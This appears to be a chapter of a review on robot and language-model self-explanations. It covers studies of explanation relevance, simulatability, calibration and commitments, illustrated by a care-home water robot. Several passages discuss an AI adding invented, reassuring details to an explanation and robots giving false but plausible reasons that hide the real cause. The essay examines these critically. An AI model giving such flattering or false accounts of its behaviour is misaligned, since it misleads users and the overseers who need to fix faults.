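In *Effects of a Social Robot's Self-Explanations*, Stange and Kopp (2020) compared ways for a robot to explain its behaviour. People saw the behaviours as intentional but found some more surprising or desirable than others. The robot stated what it was doing, gave a reason (a strategy or a need), or combined the two in a causal explanation. Every kind of explanation made the behaviour seem more understandable and desirable. Stating the action worked about as well as giving a reason, and the combination worked better than either.

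This seems to conflict with the kitchen survey, in which people found explanations that only named the action nearly useless. The most likely reason is that participants in that survey had just read a description of the action, so naming it added nothing. Someone who watches a robot behave oddly may not know what it is doing, and then naming the action tells them something new. The two studies also measured different things, so this is only a guess.

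Prior knowledge may also explain the mixed results for goals. In the kitchen survey, explanations that cited only the overall goal did almost as badly as those that named the action, but the user in the story had set that goal herself and so already knew it. Kaptein (2020), in *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, found a preference for goals. At a diabetes camp, he had a small Nao robot describe nine things it had done to help a fictional boy, Jimmy, manage his diabetes. The robot offered two explanations for each action. For example, it could say that it told Jimmy to take sugar when his blood sugar was low because it wanted to teach him to cope with such episodes (a goal), or because he didn't yet know how to correct his blood sugar (a belief). The participants, 19 children aged 8 to 11 and 19 parents, chose the explanation that better helped them understand the robot.

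Children and adults both preferred goals to beliefs. The median child chose goals for six of the nine actions and the median adult for seven, a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.042). The difference is small and both groups preferred goals, so the result does not justify having robots give goals to adults and beliefs to children.

Kaptein points to earlier experiments in which people who knew the subject preferred explanations that cited goals, and people who didn't preferred ones that cited beliefs. The children at the camp had diabetes and the adults were raising them, so both groups knew the subject well. If that pattern holds, a robot could choose its explanations better by finding out what someone knows than by guessing their age.

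#### Causes, roles and wording

The experiment by Galeas and colleagues comes closest to the corridor example. Their program matches a question to an event in the log, predicts from the wording whether the speaker is a resident, a relative or a technician, and retrieves the event's causes. It combines fixed descriptions of these causes into a sentence, and a language model then rewrites that sentence. The researchers compared four versions of the rewriting step, giving the model the causes alone, the causes and the question, the causes and the speaker's role, or all three.

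Thirty people, most of them staff in a university electronics department, chose the best of the four explanations for each of 12 combinations of question and role. The version with all three kinds of information won every time, with between 53% and 100% of the votes. Overall it received 72% of the 360 choices, compared with 16% for causes and role, and about 6% for each of the others. (The paper's conclusion describes this as 72% of participants, but it is a share of the choices.)

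The result is less informative about relevance than it looks, because all four versions started from the same causes. The experiment therefore mainly tested wording, not which causes to select. Some of the losing explanations also contained mistakes. When a relative asked about her father, Alberto, a version generated without the question greeted her with "Good morning, Alberto!" Participants also chose on behalf of residents, relatives and technicians, and the researchers accept that this is no substitute for asking real residents, relatives and technicians.

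The program correctly identified the role for 76 of 90 questions (84%) that participants made up while imagining themselves in each role. That is impressive for a method that uses only wording, but it would fail in the corridor, where all three people use the same words. There the robot would need another clue, such as a staff badge.

#### Refusing for two reasons at once

Sometimes a robot has two good reasons to refuse a command and has to decide whether to give both. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues studied commands that were both wrong and difficult in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*. In their videos, someone told a Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Participants had already read that pushing would be somewhat challenging for the robot and throwing nearly impossible. Ninety-seven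 Americans each saw three of the nine combinations of action and cup contents and picked their preferred refusal from four options.

| What the refusal included | Choices, of 291 |
|---|---|
| That the act would be wrong | 132 (45%) |
| That it would be wrong and might fail | 126 (43%) |
| No reason | 20 (7%) |
| That it might fail | 13 (4%) |

According to Hanson and colleagues, a robot that mentions only that an act is wrong may seem capable of it, while one that mentions only the difficulty may seem willing to do it if it could. Giving both reasons avoids these misunderstandings and satisfies the maxim of quantity, but it takes longer and may make the moral objection sound less serious. Some participants thought the robot's throwing ability was irrelevant, but another wanted to hear about it because a user might one day ask the robot to throw something away.

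Hanson and colleagues recommend that robots always give the moral reason and mention their abilities selectively. The advice to give the moral reason has strong support, since 89% of the choices included it. The results give little guidance on when to mention ability, because people's choices hardly varied with how hard or how wrong the act was. Participants also knew the robot's limits in advance, so they were judging information they didn't need.

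We also can't tell from people's preferences which reasons the robot actually had. When the robot was told to push the cup, it cited a 10% chance of failing as a reason to refuse, and 42 of 97 choices favoured including this. But if a robot normally attempts tasks with a 90% chance of success, the 10% chance of failing would have made no difference to its decision.

### Measuring relevance

All these studies measured relevance by asking people to rate explanations or say which they preferred. This is quick and works well for comparing explanations that are equally true. But the ratings don't show whether an explanation was useful, or whether a plausible one was false. The people giving them also often have no stake in the answer, such as a department employee imagining himself as a thirsty resident.

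A researcher could instead check whether the listener has to ask again. "One of my entry conditions failed" would score badly because it invites the question "which one?" But people also stop asking when they give up, or when a false answer satisfies them. And a good answer often leads to new questions, as when the resident hears about quiet hours and asks who set them. A fairer count would include only questions that keep the original foil, because those show that the first answer didn't address it.

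The most demanding measure is whether the listener can do what she needs to do after hearing the explanation. For example, researchers could ask nurses to get the robot into room 12 before three o'clock and time how long they take after different explanations. This measure doesn't cover people who only wanted to understand. False explanations can also score well. If the robot falsely tells a resident "my battery is low, please ring for a nurse", she will get her water as quickly as if it had told the truth. Researchers therefore also need to check the explanations' fidelity.

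Being able to act on an explanation is also different from doing what the robot suggests. In another study, Kaptein followed children aged 6 to 14 with type 1 diabetes for two and a half to three months as they used a support system that included a robot and an on-screen version of it. The system alternated between cognitive explanations, emotional explanations and no explanation. To his surprise, the children followed its suggestions, such as playing a quiz, more often when it gave no explanation. Obedience can be a misleading measure of relevance, because a child who hears that the quiz is meant to teach her about low blood sugar may understand perfectly and decide that she already knows enough.

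### Selecting causes without inventing them

A robot that adapts its explanations to each listener can easily end up telling people what they like to hear. In one question tested by Galeas and colleagues, a relative asks why the robot is moving around her father's room. According to the log entry, the robot had finished a request, notified the therapist, and was moving to random places in a set area to look for something to do. Of the 30 participants, 26 preferred an answer in which the robot was looking for ways to help him, "perhaps by reminding him of his medication schedule", although the entry doesn't mention medication.

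A version that stayed closer to the log got one vote. The two answers also differed in other ways, so the mention of medication may not be why people preferred the other one. When the speaker was a resident, a chatty answer with a similar addition lost by 14 votes to 16. Still, the example shows how the problem can arise. The causes came from the log, but the language model added a detail that a worried relative would be glad to hear, and the system had no step for checking the finished answer against the log.

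A simple rule would prevent this. When a robot adapts an answer to the listener, it may leave out causes but must not invent them. Adapting the answer may therefore lower its recall in the fidelity score, but never its precision. The three corridor answers follow this rule, and the answer about medication breaks it.

The rule is harder to defend when the dropped cause is the one that matters most. Suppose the care home adds a fourth condition, that the room must be on a list of occupied rooms. Staff took room 12 off the list when the previous occupant left, and nobody put it back when the new resident arrived. The robot's rule is now:

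Enter = Door × Charge × (1 − Quiet) × Listed

At 14:00 this gives 1 × 1 × 0 × 0 = 0, because quiet hours and the list would each have kept the robot out. "It is quiet hours" is true, and the resident will probably accept it. "According to my list, nobody lives in your room" is embarrassing for the care home and rather insulting to her, so a system that learned from listeners' ratings would soon stop saying it. But after quiet hours end at 15:00, the equation gives 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, and the result will stay 0 until someone corrects the list. The rule therefore lets the robot answer with quiet hours alone, which hides the error in the list, the only problem anyone needs to fix.

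The rule therefore needs a second part, that a robot may not leave out a cause the listener needs to know about to get what she is asking for. Checking the answer against the causal model catches this omission. Switching off quiet hours alone would not bring the robot into the room, so the robot has to mention the list as well: "Your room is missing from my list, so I won't come in even after quiet hours. Please ask a nurse to add it."

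This check isn't enough by itself. Suppose instead that the list is correct, but someone has accidentally set quiet hours in room 12 to last all day. Switching them off would bring the robot in, so the explanation "it is quiet hours" passes the check. But a resident who believes that quiet hours end at three will still expect the robot to come after that, and it won't. The robot needs information about what she believes, as well as what is in its log, to determine that it must mention the faulty setting.

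A robot should keep some causes private. Galeas and colleagues warn that a robot in elder care should not talk about sensitive matters such as a resident's physical or mental fitness, particularly in common rooms where others can hear. They also suggest badges to keep private information from outsiders, since anyone can claim to be a relative. Suppose staff took room 12 off the robot's round because a doctor had limited how much the resident may drink, and a visitor asks why the robot went past. If it says only "It is quiet hours", the visitor may bring the resident a glass of water. The robot can protect her privacy and still make clear that its explanation is incomplete by saying, "It is quiet hours, and there is another reason that I can't discuss. Please speak to a nurse before you bring her anything."

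## Prospective reliability: does the explanation help people predict the robot?

After the resident of room 12 hears why the robot went past, she has to decide whether to wait for it. She will use its answer to predict what it will do next, even if the robot said nothing about the rest of the afternoon. Prospective reliability is how well the answer helps her make that prediction. An answer can be unreliable in this sense even if the robot promised nothing.

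### Two ways to score a forecast

One way to check an explanation is to work out what it implies about other situations and see whether the system behaves accordingly. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a language model that says dolphins swim because "all aquatic animals swim". A user would infer that the model will also say that starfish swim. If it then says that they don't, the explanation has misled the user. This suggests a score that we can call forecast accuracy:

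Forecast accuracy = implied predictions that come true ÷ all implied predictions

The other way is to have people predict the robot's behaviour with and without the explanation, and compare the results:

Prediction gain = share correct with the explanation − share correct without it

People who already predict nine situations out of ten correctly have little room to improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore divides the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

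Normalized gain = (share correct with − share correct without) ÷ (1 − share correct without)

Suppose researchers describe 20 situations to residents and ask whether the robot will come in. Residents who have heard no explanation get 12 right (0.6), and residents who have heard "it is quiet hours" get 17 right (0.85). The prediction gain is 0.25 and the normalized gain is 0.25 ÷ 0.4 = 0.625, so the explanation prevented five of the eight mistakes residents would otherwise have made.

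Suppose also that the explanation implies a definite prediction in 16 of the 20 situations, and that the robot behaves as predicted in 15 of them. The explanation's forecast accuracy is then 15 ÷ 16, or about 0.94. It implies nothing about the other four situations, such as what the robot does when a visitor is standing in the doorway. Residents who follow the explanation in the 16 situations it covers and guess two of the other four correctly will get 17 of the 20 right.

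The two scores can differ widely. "I stay out when the door is shut" has perfect forecast accuracy but almost no prediction gain, because everybody already expects that. An explanation can also imply correct predictions but lead listeners to make wrong ones. Its forecast accuracy would then be high, but its prediction gain would be low, or even negative if listeners would have predicted better without it.

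### No water at three o'clock

Suppose that it is 14:00, quiet hours are on and the battery is at 15%, so that either would have kept the robot out. "It is quiet hours" names a real factor. The resident knows that quiet hours end at three, so she doesn't ring for a nurse. At 15:00 the rule gives:

Enter = Door × Charge × (1 − Quiet) = 1 × 0 × (1 − 0) = 0

No water comes. The explanation had perfect precision because everything it cited was a cause, but the one prediction that mattered to her was false.

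Naming both causes would have stopped her from counting on three o'clock, but it wouldn't have told her when to expect the robot. Suppose it goes to its charger at four. That schedule didn't affect what it did at two, so an explanation could name every cause of its behaviour then and still leave out the schedule. To predict what the robot will do, people also need to know how the causes will change. The robot could say, "It is quiet hours and my battery is low. I charge at four, so please ring for a nurse if you are thirsty before then."

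A false explanation can also predict well for a long time. Suppose the robot falsely says, "My motors have to cool down between one and three." Over ten ordinary afternoons, with the door open and the battery charged, this explanation and the quiet-hours rule would both correctly predict that the robot goes past at 14:00.

Suppose a nurse switches off quiet hours in room 12 for the next five afternoons, and the robot comes in at 14:00 each day. Anyone who had heard about quiet hours and knew they were off would have predicted this. The story about the motors would have led people to predict wrongly all five times, lowering its forecast accuracy from 10 out of 10 to 10 out of 15. Researchers who test only ordinary afternoons therefore won't discover that the story is false, so they also need to test situations in which someone has changed the real cause.

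The false explanation does harm even when its predictions are correct. A nurse who wants the robot to bring water at two o'clock would call an engineer about the motors, when she only needs to change a setting on the tablet.

### Would the robot have waved at Bob?

*What Would I Do If...?* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2024) tested whether explanations help people predict a robot they have just met. ARI, a social robot with a tablet, stood unsupervised in the entrance hall of a university building for eight hours a day over four days. It tried to attract the attention of passers-by, and those who approached could take a short test in Catalan on the tablet.

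The robot used a camera to detect people. For each person, it calculated an engagement value from how far away they were and whether they and the robot were looking at each other. The person's score was this value multiplied by the robot's confidence that it had detected their body correctly. If the highest score was above a threshold, the robot looked at the person with that score, made a happy expression and waved. Otherwise, it looked straight ahead and made a general greeting.

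A program generated the explanations by searching a causal model of this process, much as in the behaviour-tree method. For each variable, it looked for a threshold at which the decision would have been different. For example, if the robot would have chosen differently had Person A been at least three metres away, the program could give Person A's distance as the reason. If it found several reasons, it chose one at random.

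Visitors saw a picture of the robot's latest decision, with the people in it labelled by letters. They were randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first read only what the robot had done, such as "I tried to get Person A to talk to me." The second also read the reason, such as that Person A was looking at the robot. The third read the reason and a counterfactual, such as that the robot would have tried to talk to Person B if Person A had not been looking.

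Visitors then had to imagine that a person called Bob was also in the scene, typically two metres away and looking at the robot. The question changed something about Bob that involved the same variable as the explanation, and asked what the robot would do. Visitors could choose one of three decisions, only one of which was correct, or answer "I don't know". A correct answer scored 1, an incorrect one −1 and "I don't know" 0. The researchers excluded 23 of the 115 people who took the test because they had interacted with the robot before.

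| What visitors read | Number of visitors | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision only | 30 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| The decision and a reason | 31 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| The decision, a reason and a counterfactual statement | 31 | 0.03 | 0.91 |

Love and colleagues report that visitors who read a reason predicted the robot significantly better than those who read only the decision (p < 0.05). Visitors who also read a counterfactual statement did significantly worse than those who read only the reason, and about as well as those who had no explanation (p = 0.43).

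These significance levels are hard to reconcile with the table. The first two means differ by 0.17, with a rough 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.63, and the last two differ by 0.20, with an interval from about −0.25 to 0.65. Neither difference would be significant in a simple comparison. The researchers used a regression that they call logistic, but they report statistics that normally accompany linear regression, so it is unclear why their results differ so much from the simple comparison. Rough counts of correct answers, reconstructed from the means and standard deviations, are about 14 of the 30 visitors without an explanation, 16 of the 31 who read a reason and 13 of the 31 who also read a counterfactual statement. Someone should repeat the experiment with more people before designers rely on either finding.

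The design is still a good model for later work. The robot made real decisions, a program explained them on the spot, and the people who answered the questions had met the robot. The test also measured what they could predict instead of how much they liked the explanation.

#### Why might a counterfactual statement hurt?

Love's research poster, *Fostering human-robot mutual understanding by explaining the internal beliefs*, lists "why counterfactual statements decreased prediction performance" as a question for future studies. This wording is right if the comparison is with visitors who read only a reason, but the study found no significant decrease compared with no explanation. The poster's summary of the results says only that reasons with counterfactual statements did not improve understanding.

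The poster's hypothesis is that longer explanations demand more mental effort. The paper suggests this too, and also that some visitors may have inferred a preference the robot didn't have. In one example, the robot told visitors that it had tried to talk to Person A because Person C was not very interested, and that it would have chosen Person C otherwise. Some visitors may have concluded that the robot preferred Person C, but it had no favourite and would have greeted whoever had the highest score. Anyone who believed in the preference would probably have been wrong about Bob.

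The experiment did not measure mental effort or what visitors thought the robot preferred, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities, but it does offer a clue. Counterfactual statements hurt predictions most when the explanation concerned mutual gaze, where visitors who read them did significantly worse than visitors given no explanation. Questions about distance seemed easier, with a mean score of 0.37, compared with slightly below zero for each of the other three variables, though the groups were too small for firm conclusions. If length were the only problem, it's not obvious why the subject of the explanation would matter so much.

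Counterfactuals can still be suitable for finding causes, since the program used them to find the reasons that seemed to help. But it may be better for a robot to tell people only the result and leave out the calculation.

### Predicting what a language model will answer

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of test a simulatability test, because participants have to simulate the system in their heads. Most recent tests use language models that answer questions. These tests matter for social robots because many of them now use such models to talk and sometimes to make decisions.

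Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict the answers of a "robot", which was really the language model GPT-4. Volunteers saw its answer to a yes/no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and predicted its answer to a related one, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. They did this first without the robot's explanation and then with it.

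Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalized gain of about 5%. With 700 predictions in each phase, a difference of two percentage points could well be random, and the second phase also let people think again. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. This combination is dangerous because a resident who is confident but wrong about when the robot will come will wait for it, when an unsure resident might ring for a nurse.

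Volunteers did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and from this a volunteer wrongly predicted that the robot would call police work dangerous.

Researchers often use a second language model as the predictor because it is cheaper than recruiting people. In the same study, explanations made a weaker model's predictions more accurate by about 30 percentage points on average, and a stronger model's by about 15. On items that both people and a language model had judged, their predictions agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A large gain for a language model is therefore poor evidence that residents or nurses would benefit.

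#### What makes the predictions better

Tests that use language models as predictors can still help researchers compare kinds of explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), three language models answered questions about short passages, and another model predicted their answers to further questions. The table shows, in percentage points, the gain in exactly correct predictions.

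| Explanation | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18 to 24 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 10 to 17 |
| A justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| Influential evidence, reworded to read smoothly | about 2 |
| The most influential word or phrase | −1 to 1 |

Smooth wording barely helped the predictor. A single word was nearly useless, even when the method for finding influences had ranked it highly, probably because it meant little without its context. A robot that answers "lights" when asked why it went past would have the same problem.

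Step-by-step reasoning helped the predictor most, but much of its value may have been unrelated to how the particular model made decisions. When Hong and Roth gave the predictor Llama's reasoning and asked it to predict other models' answers, the gain fell only from 24.0 to an average of 18.2 points. Most of the gain apparently came from information about the passage, such as the fact that it did not contain the answer.

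*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports a similar comparison across medical, business and ethical decisions. The normalized gain was between 11% and 37% for the 18 models tested. For the three strongest models in each family, the researchers also replaced each model's explanation with a different model's explanation of the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so the original explanations contained only a little that the other model's lacked. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

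Studies of robots could use a similar control. Researchers could give one group of residents the water robot's explanation and another group an explanation from someone who had watched the robot but never seen its log. If both groups predicted the robot's behavior equally well, the first group would have learned from the robot's explanation only what an attentive observer could have told them.

#### Information that does not connect cause and behaviour

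In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in answers to real users' prompts instead of setting it up. An automated investigator flagged odd answers and edited the prompts to find their causes. In one case, the language model Gemma misdescribed the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the code called two of its values "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

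The researchers then used such edits to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. A predictor judged whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour, either from the conversation alone or with help from one of the tools. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For one tool, a judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit had changed the behaviour.

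The water robot would fail in the same way if it listed the state of its three conditions without saying which one had kept it out.

Karvonen and colleagues had more success training models to predict how edits would change their own answers than training them to write open explanations, which gave mixed results. The improvement in prediction carried over to new cases and to a different source of prompts. This suggests that asking a robot a direct question such as "would you come in if quiet hours were off?" might get a more useful answer than asking "why didn't you come in?", though a resident can only ask the first question if she already suspects the cause.

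### Does it help to think of the robot as wanting something?

People also predict what a robot will do without any explanation, by working out what it probably wants and believes. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, argue that researchers often confuse four questions: whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, what mental states people ascribe to them, and whether ascribing those states helps people predict what robots do. In 2019 there was plenty of evidence that people interpret robots this way, but the usefulness of doing so was "largely unassessed".

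Whether explaining a machine's behavior by what it wants helps people predict it probably depends on the machine. Saying that a thermostat wants the room to be warm adds nothing to a plain account of how thermostats work. Dennett thought a chess computer was different, because in practice nobody could predict its moves without treating it as a player that wants to win.

The water robot is more like the thermostat. If the resident takes "I did not want to disturb you" literally, she will expect the robot to behave like a considerate nurse. With the door open and the battery charged, that expectation is correct in only two of the following four situations.

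| Situation | What a considerate nurse would do | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 12:30, resident asleep | Stay out | Comes in |
| 14:00, resident asleep | Stay out | Goes past |
| 14:00, resident awake and calling | Come in | Goes past |
| 16:00, resident awake | Come in | Comes in |

The forecast accuracy is 0.5. With the shorter explanation "I stay out between one and three", the listener would get all four forecasts right. If a robot actually estimates whether someone is asleep, the mental explanation would help people predict it much better, and a list of the light and sound levels at which it enters would be hard for anyone to use.

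Thellman and Ziemke recommend using false-belief tasks to test whether mental states are useful for predicting a robot. In these tasks, a participant knows something that the robot does not, so they have to work out what the robot believes to predict what it will do. Their later experiments with the robot Pepper and the hidden ball took this approach, and people's predictions improved as they watched what the robot did. Mental states may therefore be useful for predicting a robot once people know what it can perceive.

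### Robots that state their own chances

A person who works with a robot may care less about what it will do than about whether it will be right. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) studied this with a simulated scout robot. Participants searched eight buildings in a town on each of three missions. The robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous, and the participant then decided whether to put on protective gear. Putting on the gear took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and meant starting again.

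One version of the robot was always right. Another had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so it was wrong about one time in six. Some participants heard only the robot's verdict, while others also heard how confident it was, as in "I am 78% confident about this assessment", or what its camera, microphone and chemical sensor had detected. The researchers recruited 160 people online and analysed data from 140.

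Explanations made no significant difference with the robot that was always right. With the faulty robot, they made a large one:

| With the faulty robot | Verdict only | Verdict and confidence | Verdict and observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Recommendations followed | 74% | 85% | 82% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 92% | 87% |
| Successful missions | 52% | 97% | 94% |

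Explaining made a significant difference on every measure except how often people followed the robot's recommendations. Someone who ignored only the robot's mistakes would have followed about 83% of its recommendations, and participants who heard an explanation followed close to that share. They also made more correct decisions than those who heard none, so they seem to have learned when to ignore the robot.

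Participants trusted the faulty robot almost as much as the flawless one if it explained itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that this was reasonable, because a robot that reveals when it might be wrong is more useful than one that doesn't. They were more concerned that people who heard only confidence levels felt they understood how the robot made decisions. A confidence level doesn't explain how the robot decides, and it would not have helped anyone discover that the camera was broken. The researchers measured understanding only by asking people whether they understood, so we don't know whether either explanation would have helped them predict the robot's next mistake.

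#### Working out a chance of success

In *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich describe a way for a robot to estimate its chance of completing a task. Every program that controls a robot relies on assumptions, for example that the robot can grip the objects in front of it. The designers list these assumptions and write a checker for each one. A statistical model then learns from past attempts how violated assumptions affect the chance of success.

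The robot can report which assumptions are violated, how likely it is to succeed, and how that likelihood would change if an assumption were satisfied. In one example, a simulated robot arranging blocks on a table estimates its chance of success at 0.05 and says it would have been 0.75 if it had been able to grip the blocks. A listener can use these estimates to judge whether fixing the problem is worth the effort, which they couldn't do if the robot only said "I can't grip the blocks."

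To be reliable, such a forecast has to be calibrated, meaning that when the robot forecasts a 75% chance of success, it should succeed about 75% of the time. A single failure doesn't prove a 75% forecast wrong, so checking calibration requires many attempts. Cao and colleagues trained their model on 47 simulated attempts and tested it on 19. The average gap between predicted and actual success was 8.6 percentage points, which is encouraging, but 19 attempts at one simulated task are very few. They have not yet tested the explanations on users, who would first need variable names such as "setup_grippable" translated.

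Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If the water robot succeeds on 60% of its visits and always says "I have a 60% chance of bringing you water", it is perfectly calibrated, but residents can't tell which visits are more likely to succeed. They need a robot that says 95% before some visits and 10% before others, and succeeds at about those rates.

### Chance, unfamiliar situations and software updates

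If a robot's behaviour is partly random, no explanation can make it fully predictable. Suppose the water robot enters a room four times out of five, and nothing distinguishes the times it doesn't. The best prediction is that it will always enter, which is right 80% of the time. Researchers should therefore estimate the highest achievable score before they attribute wrong predictions to the explanation.

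*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimates how much inconsistent answers limit prediction by asking two models the same questions repeatedly. An ideal predictor, which always chose a model's most likely answer, would have had a normalized gain of 77.8% for one model and 91.0% for the other. The actual gains were about 35% for both, so inconsistent answers explain less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

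Inconsistency may also stop people from seeing a robot's behaviour as a response to what it perceives. In *How Can We Make Robots Intelligible?*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed participants an on-screen robot that turned its camera towards a target and reached out an arm. They varied how often the arm's movement matched what the camera had apparently seen, and used reaction times to infer whether people spontaneously adopted the robot's point of view. They conclude that the two have to match more than 90% of the time for people to keep seeing a causal link. Reaction times are an indirect measure, and the robot gave no explanations. But if the result holds more widely, a resident may stop believing "I saw that your door was shut" from a robot whose behaviour fits its perceptions only 80% of the time.

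Prediction scores also depend heavily on the situations that researchers choose, so a single score means little without a description of those situations. In the study with 28 volunteers, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 6, depending on how the researchers generated the second question. For the 18 language models, the average normalized gain was 6.0% on moral dilemmas and 42.8% on diagnosing diabetes.

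Everyone can easily predict what the robot will do in situations too similar to the original, whereas very different situations may test knowledge that the explanation was not meant to provide. A resident who is told "It is quiet hours" can't infer from this what the robot will do during a fire alarm. Counting a wrong guess about the alarm against the explanation's forecast accuracy would be unfair, but her ignorance is still a problem if she assumes that the robot will come to help her. The robot or the staff should tell her which situations the explanation doesn't cover.

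A forecast can also fail because the robot has changed since it gave the explanation. Suppose that on Monday it correctly says, "I stay out between one and three", but overnight a software update changes its quiet hours to between noon and two. On Tuesday, the resident expects the robot at 12:30, but it goes past without coming in. Monday's explanation was faithful and would have correctly predicted the robot's behaviour before the update. Robots that keep learning can change in the same way without an update, perhaps without anyone noticing.

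To find out what went wrong, researchers should test an explanation on the version of the robot that gave it and again on later versions. An explanation that fails on the original version was unreliable from the start, while one that fails only on a later version has gone out of date. This distinction will help an engineer, but the resident is left thirsty in both cases. The robot could protect her by keeping a record of what it has told each person and checking those explanations after every change. It could then tell her on Tuesday morning, "Quiet hours have moved. I now stay out between noon and two."

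## Explanations that commit the robot to future conduct

If quiet hours move overnight and the resident of room 12 was relying only on a forecast, a timely correction from the robot is all she can ask for. But if the robot had said, "It is quiet hours, but I will come at three," and three o'clock passes without any water, she will conclude that her information was wrong and also feel that the robot, or someone responsible for it, has let her down.

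A failed forecast needs correcting, but when a commitment fails, the conduct is at fault. *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar distinction between descriptive and normative expectations. If you expect a friend to have a beer because she always does, your expectation is descriptive, and you are surprised but not bothered if she doesn't. If you expect a friend to give up his seat on the subway to an older person and he doesn't, you may well reproach him. That expectation is normative, because people respond to its failure with blame, sanctions or a demand for justification.

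Prospective reliability can mean that a robot does what its explanation led people to predict, or that it does what the explanation entitled them to expect. If a robot never comes when it says it will, a resident can learn to predict that it won't come, but she still has grounds for complaint.

### How giving a reason can bind someone

A robot that explains its behaviour by saying "It is quiet hours" has not made a promise. *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction* (Michael and Salice, 2016) uses the term "commitment in the strict sense" for the standard philosophical account, in which one agent owes another an action because she gave an assurance and the other acknowledged it, and both know this.

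However, an explanation can create obligations without any such assurance. In *The Folk Psychological Spiral*, Andrews (2015) imagines arriving late to a meeting and blaming the traffic. If the traffic is usually heavy at that hour, her excuse commits her to allowing for it next time, so it only works once in a while. If she says instead that she thought the first agenda items didn't concern her, and her colleagues tell her that they did, she can't use that excuse again.

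If a trolley in the corridor blocks the robot's view and the robot says "I thought your door was shut", the resident will probably accept this once. By the third time in a week, she will expect someone to have moved the trolley, although nobody promised to.

### The self-regulation view

Many philosophers have assumed that we ascribe beliefs and desires mainly to predict and explain behaviour, a view known as mindreading. Proponents of mindshaping argue that these ascriptions mainly regulate behaviour, by holding people to shared norms that make them easier to understand. In *First-person Folk Psychology*, De Bruin (2016) applies a version of this idea to what people say about themselves, building on Victoria McGeer's notion of self-regulative agency, as he had in earlier work with Strijbos.

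De Bruin describes a man who has decided to stop smoking but keeps wanting a cigarette. When he says "I really believe I should stay inside" as his friends go out to smoke, he both reports a belief and commits himself to act on it. His partner advises him to find out what sets off his smoking and to ask his friends not to offer him cigarettes. The philosopher Richard Moran would consider this bad advice, because the man would be managing his behavior as if it were someone else's instead of making up his mind by weighing reasons. McGeer, however, counts such measures, including writing notes to oneself, as part of being a responsible agent.

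The view supports an argument about explanations:

1. Someone who gives a reason for what she did entitles others to expect later conduct that fits it.
2. People can bring their later conduct into line with the reasons they have given, and others press them to do so.
3. When they succeed, those reasons are a reliable guide to what they will do.
4. They can succeed even if the reason played no part in the original act.
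5. So an explanation that was wrong about the past can still be reliable about the future.

Only premise 2 needs evidence, and there is some. In later versions of the swapped-photograph experiment, people who had defended a face they hadn't chosen tended to pick that face when they chose again. But they had little reason to resist the change, whereas a smoker has to overcome a habit.

One objection is that this excuses confabulation. The manager who hired Tim over Arya because of an unconscious bias said that Tim had more experience. If she ranks every later candidate by experience, her explanation becomes a good guide to her decisions, but Arya still didn't get the job.

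Defenders can reply that the manager's later conduct only gives us grounds to trust her when she cites experience in future, and does not make her original statement true. They can add that she should also withdraw the explanation if someone shows her what really decided the matter, and that people whose conduct keeps failing to match their words lose their authority to speak for themselves.

This reply answers the charge, but it also shows how much the view depends on people knowing what causes their actions. The manager can hardly correct for a bias she has never noticed, and the smoker will probably fail if he doesn't know that stress makes him reach for a cigarette. McGeer herself says that people need to see themselves as they see others, as subject to influences that they mostly can't detect by introspection.

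### Does the argument carry over to robots?

Premise 2 is false of most robots with a separate explainer. The manager who explains her choice will also make the next one. The water robot's controller, however, decides where to go without any record of what the language model told the resident, so the robot's explanations cannot affect what it does later. Engineers could connect the two parts, but some philosophers would still deny that the robot was making a commitment.

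*(How) Can robots make commitments?* (2014) took a pragmatic approach to this question. Michael and Salice develop the approach at greater length, beginning with the objection "But robots can't commit!" Keeping a commitment means resisting more tempting options, yet a robot always takes the option its program ranks highest. If programmers rank promised actions highest, the robot will do what it promised, but perhaps only because of its program.

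Michael and Salice leave open whether robots can have commitments in the strict sense, and ask instead how to design robots that people treat as if they had commitments. People already treat some objects this way, though they would never say the objects had obligations. For example, a man whose phone dies when he needs the address of a party may be as angry as if it had betrayed him.

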